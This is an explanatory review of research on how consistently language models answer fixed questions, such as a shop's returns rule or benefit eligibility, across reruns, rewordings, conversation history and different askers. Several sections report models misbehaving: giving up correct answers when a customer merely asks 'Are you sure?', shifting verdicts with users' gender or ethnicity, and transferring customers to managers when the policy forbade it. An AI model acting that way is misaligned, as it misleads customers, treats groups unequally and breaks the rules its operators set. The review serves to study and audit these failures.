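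Stable totals can also include errors that repeat on every run. One Scrum question asks whether the Product Owner, a role in the team, is mainly responsible for engaging stakeholders. All three models said yes, but according to the answer key, the 2020 guide gives this job to the whole team. Vilar and colleagues suspect that the models learned the popular view from years of blogs and courses. Telling the models to rely on the guide didn't fix the error. Models could make the same kind of error about a shop's returns rule if it differs from most shops' rules.

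### Close cases

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, deliberately used hard questions, drawn from 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. A language model condensed each case into the facts and the best arguments for each side and changed the names. For every case, the researchers then asked three other models 20 times each, at temperature zero, which party should win.

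| Model | Questions with both verdicts in 20 runs | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users could not change from 1, gave both verdicts on 14 of the 50 questions it answered.

These percentages are the share of questions with at least one dissenting answer in 20, not flip rates. Many of the questions that counted as unstable for GPT-4o and Gemini had only a few dissenting answers. The percentages also rise with the number of runs, because a short series can easily miss a rare verdict.

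A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In each pair, the model had weighed the arguments differently. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model as a judge. The finding has little bearing on the sale jacket case, where the rule requires no weighing of arguments, but it is more relevant to the case of the parcel that a neighbour took in.

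A question that is unstable for one model may be stable for another. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, though that is about twice the 11.5 expected if instability were unrelated between models. An auditor therefore can't find one model's unstable questions by testing a different model, or by picking questions that look hard to a person.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows the effect of closeness more directly, using Jev, a grading model that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, the probability changed at least slightly in most cases, but only about 3% of the yes/no verdicts changed, all in cases where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. If the shop's assistant works similarly, most of its variation between runs will come from a few questions, and an average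 over all questions will hide how unreliable those few are.

### Answer format and length

A long or open-ended answer gives a model more chances to diverge between runs. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs were correlated with less stable text and less stable answers. Length may not be the cause, since harder questions may produce answers that are both longer and less stable.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked frontier models to list, for example, the top five reasons customers gave feedback, using the same records each time. With 1,000 records and ten runs per question, Claude Opus 4.8 had a "theme churn" of 0.765, meaning that on average only about 24% of the themes in two lists matched. A second system, also using Opus 4.8, drew on a fixed set of categories and had a churn of 0.104. That system had also sorted every record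 into categories beforehand, which left less to decide on each run, so the improvement isn't due to the answer format alone. Bagal and colleagues measured only stability and do not claim that the steadier lists were more accurate.

With long answers, even total scores can vary. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotes, and ran every model three times. GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5 on one summary measure, and GPT-5.4 mini ranged from 60.3 to 68.8. Someone who saw only one run of each model could easily have misjudged the gap between them.

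A simple verdict can still vary if the work leading up to it is complicated. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts through two versions of a security-checking pipeline, ten times each. On average, the most common verdict on a prompt came up in about 81% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same verdict in all ten runs on 7 prompts with one version and 11 with the other.

### Model size and multi-step tasks

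Larger models tend to be more consistent when a multiple-choice question is repeated. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times and called the answers consistent if at least nine were the same. The table shows some of their results on a general-knowledge test. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learned in training.

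| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Consistent questions | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 59.0% | 0.4 points | 53% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 42.8% | 0.6 points | 11% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% | 16% |

The first row is another case of unstable answers despite a stable total. Accuracy barely moved, although almost half of the questions failed the consistency test. In the third row, nearly all of the larger model's errors are consistent, so rerunning questions or taking a vote over its answers would reveal almost none of them. Pinhanez and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model may also have seen some of the test questions in training, which would make it look more consistent than it would be on a new policy.

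Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, found a different pattern for AI agents, which act as well as answer. They tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times with the temperature set to zero where users could set it. One of their two benchmarks simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and may change a booking or issue a refund. Outcome consistency, which measures how consistently repeated runs of the same task succeed or fail, was low to modest for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

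Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. The consistency measure may also explain part of the pattern, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. On the hardest tasks of the other benchmark, which tests general assistants, the researchers attribute some models' higher consistency to repeated failure.

Small differences also have more chances to grow in multi-step tasks. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, an agent handling a refund request might ask the customer a question on one run, check the account on another, and pass the case to a human on a third. Each choice changes the agent's next input. Atil and colleagues calculate that if a dialogue system makes four decisions in a row and each is 95% stable, the whole sequence is only about 81% stable (0.95⁴).

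The airline test is closer to real customer service than any multiple-choice test, but its results don't isolate the noise in a single answer, because the simulated customer's messages to the agent may differ between runs. Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain the inconsistency. The researchers used only the 26 of 50 tasks that had passed an outside check, and consistency on these was not reliably better than on the full set.

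### Complete instructions

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked models to write code that would predict, for example, a child's risk of harm if social workers did not step in. Past records can mislead because some of the children got help, which may have lowered their risk. A program can correct for this by learning only from cases without intervention.

Five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote suitable code in 2% of healthcare responses, 23% of child-welfare responses and 78% of employment responses when the prompt gave no guidance on this point. When the prompt stated what to predict, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the answers were consistent, and 99% to 100% of them were suitable.

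Zhang and Coston pooled 30 responses from each of five models, so the lower rates don't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. A rate of 23% could mean that all five models varied from run to run, or that one was nearly always right and the others nearly always wrong. None of these experiments reran fixed policy questions on the models of late 2026 and counted the verdicts on each question, so a team that needs those counts has to rerun its own questions.

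## Experiments that reword the question

To test whether wording matters, researchers compare a model's answers to several wordings of each question, since rerunning a single wording can't show this. Average accuracy usually differs by only a few points between wordings, but the answers to many individual questions change. Some of that change comes from the models, but faulty paraphrases and rigid scoring programs can produce the same pattern.

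### Writing a fair paraphrase

All the wordings of a question must have the same right answer, which can be hard to ensure. Here are three rewordings of "My sale jacket came 12 days ago. Can I get my money back?"

| Rewording | Word overlap with the original | Right answer under the shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I bought a jacket in the sale, it arrived 12 days ago and I'd like a refund please." | 46% | No refund |
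| "The jacket I bought in the sale came 12 days ago. Can I send it back?" | 69% | Yes, for an exchange |
| "A jacket I ordered turned up 12 days ago. Could I have my money back?" | 62% | Depends on whether it was a sale item |

"Send it back" could mean a return for money or a swap. The rule bans refunds on sale goods but lets this customer exchange the jacket, so "Yes, you have 18 days left" is a correct reply. The rewording has moved the question from refunds to exchanges. An auditor who codes that "yes" as "refund" will report a contradiction even though the assistant answered both questions correctly. The last rewording doesn't mention that the jacket was on sale.

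Language models write most paraphrases for these tests, and they can easily make such slips, because in everyday speech "send it back" and "get my money back" often mean the same thing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used several safeguards. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each question following a randomly chosen tip, such as reordering the clauses, or in a set tone, such as formal or casual. They discarded a paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text. This filter removes trivial rewrites, but it can't detect a change of meaning, and all three rewordings in the table would pass it.

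In two further filters, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked whether the paraphrase and the original question entailed each other. "Can I send it back?" should fail the entailment check, because a customer who can get a refund can send the jacket back, but the reverse isn't always true. It might still pass, since a general-purpose checker has no information about this shop's different rules for refunds and exchanges.

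Finally, five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic filters on 92.4% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. The lowest figure was for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with about eight paraphrases per question. If 7.6% of those paraphrases were faulty and the faults fell at random, 47% of the questions would still have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924⁸), though many of the faults might not change the answer.

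A better way to have people review paraphrases of a policy question is to give each paraphrase, without the original, to someone who knows the returns rule and ask for the right verdict. If that verdict differs from the original's, the paraphrase has changed the question. The auditor should also rerun the original text as many times as there are paraphrases. Answers to identical text can vary even at temperature zero, and without these reruns that variation can be mistaken for an effect of wording.

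### Stable averages and unstable questions

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K and MATH-500 (harder maths). The models wrote free-form answers with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy over all wordings was typically within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points.

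The table shows some of the results in percent. "Mismatch" is the share of questions where the grade for the answer to the original wording differed from the majority grade across wordings. "Conflict" is the share where answers to at least two wordings got different grades.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mismatch | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
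| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 62.7 | 58.3 | 17.7 | 47.6 |

Across the study, mismatch reached 23.3% and conflict reached 47.6%. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, taking the majority grade did not change accuracy, even though 23.1% of the grades changed, because as many questions went from correct to incorrect as from incorrect to correct.

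Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer, since the two factual benchmarks allowed an answer to be correct, incorrect or "not attempted". Qwen3-1.7B had a conflict rate of 47.2% on SimpleQA but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so most of its conflicts must have been of this kind.

A single differing grade is enough to count as a conflict. If that happens with one of nine wordings, 8 of the 36 possible pairs disagree, or 22%. GPT-4.1's 15.1% conflict rate on GSM8K could therefore mean that only about 3% of pairs of customers would get conflicting grades. The figure is higher if the wordings split more evenly.

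### Right on any wording, right on all

Faghih and colleagues also compared how often a model answered correctly on at least one wording of a question and on every wording. Accuracy on the original question fell between the two. In some cases, counting a question as correct if the model got any wording right added about 30 percentage points. The gap was widest for models of middling accuracy and narrower, but still present, for the strongest ones.

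They interpret success on any wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it, because a model is unlikely to guess a free-form answer, such as the name of a city, by luck. That reasoning fails for most policy questions, which have few possible verdicts. An assistant that tossed a coin for each wording to choose between "refund" and "no refund" would be right on at least one of nine wordings 99.8% of the time, and on all nine only 0.2% of the time. For the shop, only the stricter measure, correctness on every wording, is useful. It resembles pass^k, with wordings in place of runs.

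The share of instability that comes from bad paraphrases depends on the model. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, mismatch barely changed for the weaker models but fell by more than a third for GPT-4.1 (from 3.1% to 2.0%) and GPT-4.1-mini (from 2.7% to 1.4%). They conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter, and the broad pattern did survive. But faulty paraphrases probably make up a growing share of the measured instability as models improve, although each drop amounts to only about ten questions and may be partly chance.

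The strongest model in the study, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025, and several of the others are small. Among six Qwen3 models, the larger ones were more consistent. Letting a model reason at length before answering improved accuracy and consistency, but some inconsistency remained. Late-2026 models are therefore likely to do better than the table suggests. On the other hand, real customers write less tidily than GPT-4.1-mini, and a model may infer something about who is asking from their dialect or spelling.

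### Multiple-choice and opinion questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much larger experiment, which tested 34 models on almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on about 70% to 85% of questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

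A stable ranking helps someone choose between two suppliers, but it is little evidence of whether two customers of the same supplier will get the same verdict. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together. Six of the 34 models had nearly identical scores, at about the level of guessing, on every benchmark. Always picking the same option number would produce such scores and would also make those models perfectly consistent. If that is what happened, the other 28 models kept one answer on only about 64% to 82% of questions.

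The paraphrases in this experiment were checked less rigorously. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the paraphrases preserved the question's meaning, since the number of different answers rose steadily as they added paraphrases, in whatever order. But adding paraphrases that changed the meaning would have the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that the paraphrases need further validation, including manual checks.

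Kamal and colleagues tested whether answers to opinion questions are more sensitive to changes in the prompt than answers to factual ones. They gave four model families three sets of questions with fixed answers and three sets about political views or values. Across all prompt changes, the most common answer had an average share of 0.849 for the fixed-answer questions and 0.787 for the opinion questions. With paraphrases alone, the shares were 0.938 and 0.888, and with near-synonyms they were almost equal, at 0.938 and 0.933.

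Fixed policy questions belong with the first group, so the shop should expect less variation than researchers find when they ask models about politics. The test was also fairly mild, because the paraphrases changed the instruction around the question rather than a customer's account of the facts.

Changing the order of the options had a far larger effect, with shares of 0.485 and 0.328. Customers don't list options when they ask about a jacket, so an auditor who lists them to make coding easier could introduce variation that customers never encounter. It's safer to ask the question as a customer would and code the reply afterwards.

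### Does the scoring create the variation?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates, and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method takes the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading the model's written reply. The other method uses a language model to compare the written reply with the right answer.

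On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under traditional scoring. With a language model as judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Using the judge raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Strict rules can produce stable scores too, if they are written carefully. For maths, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

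This is strong evidence against trusting large swings in accuracy reported by studies with rigid scoring. It also casts some doubt on the results of Lunardi and colleagues, who took each model's most probable next token as its chosen option.

But the same paper has evidence that individual answers do vary. People graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and 73% of the questions got the same grade every time. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that templates have little effect on correctness. The other 27% switched between right and wrong at least once, and rigid scoring can't be the cause, because people did the grading. Of the maths questions, which GPT-4.1-mini answered, 32% switched.

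The two sides disagree mostly because they measure different things. Hua and colleagues are right that average accuracy barely changes once the scoring is fair, and Faghih and colleagues also found small changes in the average. But Faghih's group still found conflicts on many questions, and they didn't rely on rigid scoring either. For factual questions, they accepted a grade only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it, and for maths they treated forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equal.

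Even a good judge can inflate a conflict rate. If it misgrades 1% of replies at random, about 9% of questions with nine wordings will appear to have conflicting answers even when all the model's answers are equivalent (1 − 0.99⁹). That is higher than GPT-4.1's conflict rate on MATH-500, which was 7.7%. An auditor who finds a low conflict rate should therefore have a person read the answer that differs from the rest in each conflicting set before attributing the conflict to the assistant.

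### Are models stable when they read legal text?

Insurance policies and contracts resemble a returns rule more than maths problems do. Two studies of legal text appear to reach opposite conclusions. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Prompting from the bench*) found that models' interpretations were unstable. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) found that models converged on the same answers and varied less than human readers did.

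| | Purushothama and colleagues | Arbel and Hoffman |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether an insurance policy covers a loss | Predict the effect of a hidden contract clause |
| Models | 15, mostly small and open; GPT-4 was the strongest | Six from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| What changed | The form of the question | The model and the order of the options |
| How they read the answer | Probability of "yes" or "no", or of an option, as the next token | Choice among four options |
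| Standard of comparison | About 30 lay judgements per scenario | The clause the parties had signed |

Purushothama and colleagues asked models about 138 scenarios, wording the question for each in nine ways. In one scenario, an accident damages a GPS device in a car, and the model has to decide whether the device is a "car accessory" under the policy. Some wordings were simple, such as "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", and others asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John is not covered. Models gave the same verdict across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

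For comparison, random yes-or-no answers would have produced about eight unanimous combinations (2,070 × 2 × 0.5⁹). But the models weren't all answering at random. GPT-4 was unanimous on only five scenarios, yet it gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms on 91% of all scenarios. A model that always answers "yes" can never be unanimous here, because "Is John covered?" and "Is John not covered?" need opposite replies. The test therefore largely measures how well a model handles negation.

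Some of that difficulty is relevant to the shop, because a customer might well ask, "So I can't get a refund on this?" But hardly anyone would ask whether the assistant disagrees that they are not entitled to a refund. Four of the nine forms accounted for about two-thirds of the minority verdicts, and without those four, the models were unanimous on 33% of items. The researchers compared the models' judgements with people's, but the people hadn't answered all nine forms, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more consistent.

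Seven of the 15 models also had no training in following instructions, and the researchers read each answer from the next token, which left no room for reasoning. These choices suited the paper's purpose, which was to test whether reading a lot of text is enough for a model to know how people use words, as some American judges had suggested. But they limit how far the results apply to a modern assistant. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, although its judgements still didn't track people's well.

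Arbel and Hoffman took three real contracts, hid one clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. In one dispute, an injured musician cancels a show, and the reader has to predict whether the booking agency still gets its commission. The models picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 55% for lay readers and 59% for lawyers. In a larger test with 119 recent contracts, the models averaged 87%.

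Higher accuracy explains much of the closer agreement. Two readers who spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options will agree on about 78% of questions if each is right 88% of the time, and on about 37% if each is right 55% of the time. But the models also made the same mistakes. In the larger test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54, and all six models missed the same five contracts.

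One follow-up question in the first experiment asked what price a bottle manufacturer could charge for unsold stock. The hidden clause allowed current prices, or raw material prices plus storage costs. In 84 runs the models had correctly said that the buyer must pay, but they got the price wrong in all of them, and in 81 they chose the contract price printed elsewhere in the document. People did much better on this question, even though they agreed with each other less overall.

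The models got 94% right on clauses that followed normal commercial practice, but only 60% on clauses that departed from it. A model sorted the clauses into these groups, so the split is approximate. The shop's assistant has an easier task, provided it can see the returns rule and doesn't have to guess it from what most shops do.

Purushothama and colleagues held the model fixed and changed the question, while Arbel and Hoffman mainly compared models on the same question, so neither study answers the other's question. For example, six models could agree on one wording and all change their verdict on another. Arbel and Hoffman came closest to testing rewording when they asked, in separate sessions, whether one party should win and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. They describe the answers as rarely changing, but a shop would probably not accept contradictory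 verdicts on about 15% of its questions.

Close agreement between models can also hide an ambiguity. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules didn't settle a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while 22 of the models matched or came close to the majority's reading. The same could happen with the parcel that a neighbour took in, if every model counts the 30 days from the day the neighbour received it.

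## Experiments that change the conversation or the asker

The rewording experiments gave each model only a question. A shop's assistant may also see the customer's earlier messages, notes saved from previous chats or an account profile, and it can pick up clues about who is asking from how they write. Some of this information changes the right answer, but most of it doesn't. For the sale jacket that came 12 days ago, the verdict under the shop's rule is "no refund". The table gives examples of context that should and shouldn't change that verdict.

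| What the model sees | Justifies a refund | Justifies no change |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | The customer bought the jacket after the shop dropped its sale exception | Ten complaints about a late parcel |
| Stored memory or profile | An address in a country where online buyers have 14 days to cancel | The customer's age, or a taste for short answers |
| Pushback | "Sorry, I mixed up two orders. This one was full price." | "Are you sure?" |
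| Dialect or language | Nothing in itself | A question in French or in a regional dialect |

A customer who asks in French is more likely to live in France, where the law may differ, but the assistant should ask for the address instead of assuming it.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

A customer might write "Can I get my money back?", then "It's a jacket", then "It came 12 days ago", and finally "I got it in the sale". The right verdict is "depends" after the first message and "no refund" after the last, just as it would be if the customer had stated everything at once.

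Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions for tasks including maths problems, code and database queries, and split each into pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models tested performed 39% worse on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. When they got the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions as pieces explains little of the loss.

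Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. For GPT-4o, setting the temperature to zero cut this gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the full instruction came at once. In piecemeal conversations, a gap of around 30 points remained even with both the assistant and the simulated user at temperature zero.

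Laban and Hayashi found that models often give a complete answer too early, fill in missing facts with assumptions, and then rely on that answer. In the shop example, the assistant would reply "Yes, within 30 days" to the first message and not withdraw it when the sale comes up. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the problem to models misreading what the user wants rather than to a lack of ability. The test probably understates the loss in one respect, because models could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was right. Revealing one fact per message is harsher than most real chats, but in a smaller test with two models, splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

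Newer models still have it. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of these tasks and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They also had the simulated user propose a change and then accept or reject it. A customer rejecting a change might write, "What if I'd paid full price? No, ignore that, it was in the sale."

| How the model got the task | Average accuracy |
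|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| All in one message, plus a rejected change | 84.2% |
| Piece by piece | 55.4% |
| Piece by piece, plus two clarifications | 51.0% |
| Piece by piece, plus an accepted change | 49.9% |
| Piece by piece, plus a rejected change | 47.4% |

The rejected change lowered scores by about eight points in either format, though it should have made no difference. The piecemeal loss depended heavily on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 97% to 88% on code but from 94% to 42% on database queries. Five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% on piecemeal database queries, although they differ in strength, so something in those tasks may be limiting the scores.

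Other replications also found that models do worse in longer conversations. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% before its authors trained the models to do better, and *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in longer chats than when it answered in a single turn. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 6.1 points between the opening request and the second follow-up. That test doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the judge could not see the evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests.

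None of these tasks was a policy question. The closest match to a shop's assistant is probably a system that looks up documents before it answers. Handa and Azad (2026) tested such systems on 750 questions that require combining several facts, in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* Answer quality fell by 11.7% when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. Differences between runs grew by 47%. Some of the loss came from the search and some from the model's failure to combine what the search had found. If a shop's assistant searches only for "I got it in the sale", the search could return the dates of the next sale instead of the returns rule.

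### Old messages and stored facts

Follow-up questions depend on earlier messages, so removing those messages isn't a general solution. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of each of 180 real conversations, with and without the earlier messages. In 44.7% of cases, the two answers differed enough to change what the user might do. The answer based on the full conversation was better in 36% of cases and worse in 6%. Much of this variation is warranted, since a message such as "Which one would you choose?" means little by itself.

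But the model answered only once per condition, so the 44.7% also includes random variation between runs. A third condition suggests this variation may be substantial. When a summary of up to 160 words replaced the earlier messages, the answers were about as good as those based on the full conversation, yet 30.8% still differed materially. Tannenbaum also excluded high-stakes legal, medical and financial requests, so the figures may not apply to questions about benefits.

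Earlier messages are less useful when the user changes the subject. GOV.UK Chat, a British government tool that answers from official guidance, uses previous messages to interpret new ones. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear their chats before asking about something new and says this will make the answers more accurate. The page gives no figures, but the advice fits the experiments. A chatbot needs the history to interpret "And the jacket?" after a customer's question about a coat, but not to answer a complete question about the jacket once the customer has finished with the coat.

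Stored memories may also be wrong or out of date. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models had to recall a time from a past conversation that their memory no longer held. Claude Opus never gave a wrong time when its memory was empty, but it did in 49% of cases when its memory contained one, although it always described the value as "unverified" in its explanation. An auditor who codes only the final answer would miss that warning. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a related failure, in which personalised models give factual answers that fit the user's history instead of the truth. In the jacket example, a saved note that "the customer buys at full price" could lead a model to promise a refund even though the question mentions the sale.

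### Customers who push back

"Are you sure?" contains no new fact, so it should not change a correct answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten models changed 46% of their answers on seven classification tasks after being asked this question. It also points out that each such test fixes the number of turns, the content of the challenge and whether the challenge names an answer. It cites evidence that results change substantially when the user's message is phrased as a question instead of an assertion.

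Counting changed answers doesn't show whether the changes are for the worse. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) counted both right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right. The user's challenge was always "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With room for a long reply on a general-knowledge test, the small model Qwen3-4B changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7%. With replies limited to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy didn't improve.

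If a is the accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

At the same rates, an assistant that starts at 90% would fall to about 82%, gaining 4.3 points from corrections and losing 12.2 from abandoned answers. On an easier science test, Qwen3-4B abandoned 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones. Those rates would raise the same assistant to about 92%. The shop therefore has to measure both rates on its own questions.

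Lee's design may also exaggerate the benefit of challenging a model's answer, because the models first answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Some of the corrections may come from the chance to reason rather than from the user's doubt. Even where accuracy rises, customers who object can get different answers from customers who don't. On the general-knowledge test, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but about 24% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

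Recent large models can also abandon an answer when challenged. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with simulated users in six areas. In one finance case, a client challenged a recommended hedge without giving any new facts. The models withdrew 16 of the 17 answers that had initially matched the experts' preferred one. This result comes from a single question, and the researchers caution that some of the alternatives may have been valid advice.

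### The customer's manner

The customer-service part of the same benchmark is closer to the shop's situation. It has 132 cases, each with a written policy, fixed customer facts and tools for looking up records or carrying out a decision. GPT-6 Luna played the customer in most runs. Each model handled every case three times with a neutral customer and once with each of eight customers who had a distinct manner, such as giving up early or asking for reasons. All versions of a case began with the same customer message, and the versions with those eight customers also shared the assistant's first reply.

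The assistant's handling of a case counted as complete only if it made the right decision, did the required checks first, carried out the decision and ended the case as the policy required. The detailed analysis covers 14 models, whose completion rates ranged from 22.7% to 94.1%. Twelve of them made the right decision in at least 90.8% of conversations, so most failures came from the other steps.

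| Customer | Wrong decision | Wrong ending only | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8.3% | 1.3% | 72.5% |
| Any of the eight others | 7.7% to 11.5% | up to 9.0% | 65.1% to 73.2% |

The customer's manner had little effect on the decision but clearly affected how the conversation ended. Completion fell by 7.5 points when customers wanted reasons and by 7.2 points when they gave up early. In approved cases, assistants passed the customer to a manager in 31.2% of conversations where the customer wanted reasons, compared with 3.8% of those with neutral customers. The policy did not allow these transfers.

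The failures with customers who gave up early are harder to blame on the assistant. In the 34 cases that required referral to a manager, completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7% because these customers said "never mind" before the assistant took a callback number. In five other cases, the right action depended on whether the customer kept pushing, so different handling was warranted.

Deng and colleagues chose these customers, and policies that allow referral to a manager, partly because both had affected the outcome in a pilot. The drops in completion are therefore probably larger than they would be in customer service generally. The results for the verdict are fairly reassuring. A model that refuses a refund to a neutral customer will usually also refuse it to a frustrated one, but it may not tell both customers about the exchange.

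### Signs of who is asking

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether a person's earlier writing affects the answer to a fixed question. They used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from the PRISM dataset, which records each person's gender, age, ethnicity and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before every test question, so each question's wording stayed the same while the history changed. They tested Llama3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion.

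One set of questions covered 50 US government benefits, with one eligible and one ineligible applicant for each. Another had 100 legal questions, such as whether a landlord in Seattle may raise the rent without notice. To make these legal questions close cases, the researchers set each one in the city for which the model was least certain. Models had to answer "yes" or "no", and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer.

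Both models were less likely to say that a user qualified for a benefit if the user was a woman or non-binary than if the user was a man, although gender was irrelevant to eligibility. On the legal questions, Llama3 slightly favoured women and non-binary users over men. Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than it gave white users, and gave users of mixed ethnicity less favourable ones. In some of the study's five subject areas, answers to women and men, or to Black and white users, differed significantly on more than half of the questions.

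"Significantly" here means that the shift was statistically detectable, not that the verdict changed. The average effects of gender and ethnicity on the benefit and legal questions were roughly 0.05 or less on the log-odds scale. A shift of 0.05 turns a 50% chance of an "eligible" answer into 48.8%, and a 90% chance into 89.5%. Each question was asked in thousands of conversations, which is enough to detect even shifts this small. The average may hide larger shifts on individual questions that point in opposite directions.

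The researchers also compared the answers with each other rather than with the rules. If a model answers "eligible" less often for women in both versions of a case, it wrongly turns away more eligible women but also tells fewer ineligible women that they qualify.

Earlier conversations differ in more than writing style, because people in different groups may discuss different topics and some state their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation and the chatbot involved, but not for every topic. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the study can't fully separate ethnicity from region. If an earlier message shows that the user lives in Britain, a more doubtful answer about their eligibility for some US benefits is justified.

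Dialect studies change the language more directly. Kearney and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on reasoning tasks in African American English than in standard American English, and one in which models proposed harsher sentences for defendants who wrote in African American English. Another study found no significant difference in which universities and places to live models recommended. These tasks differ from applying a returns rule, so the shop would need its own test.

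### Isolating one cue

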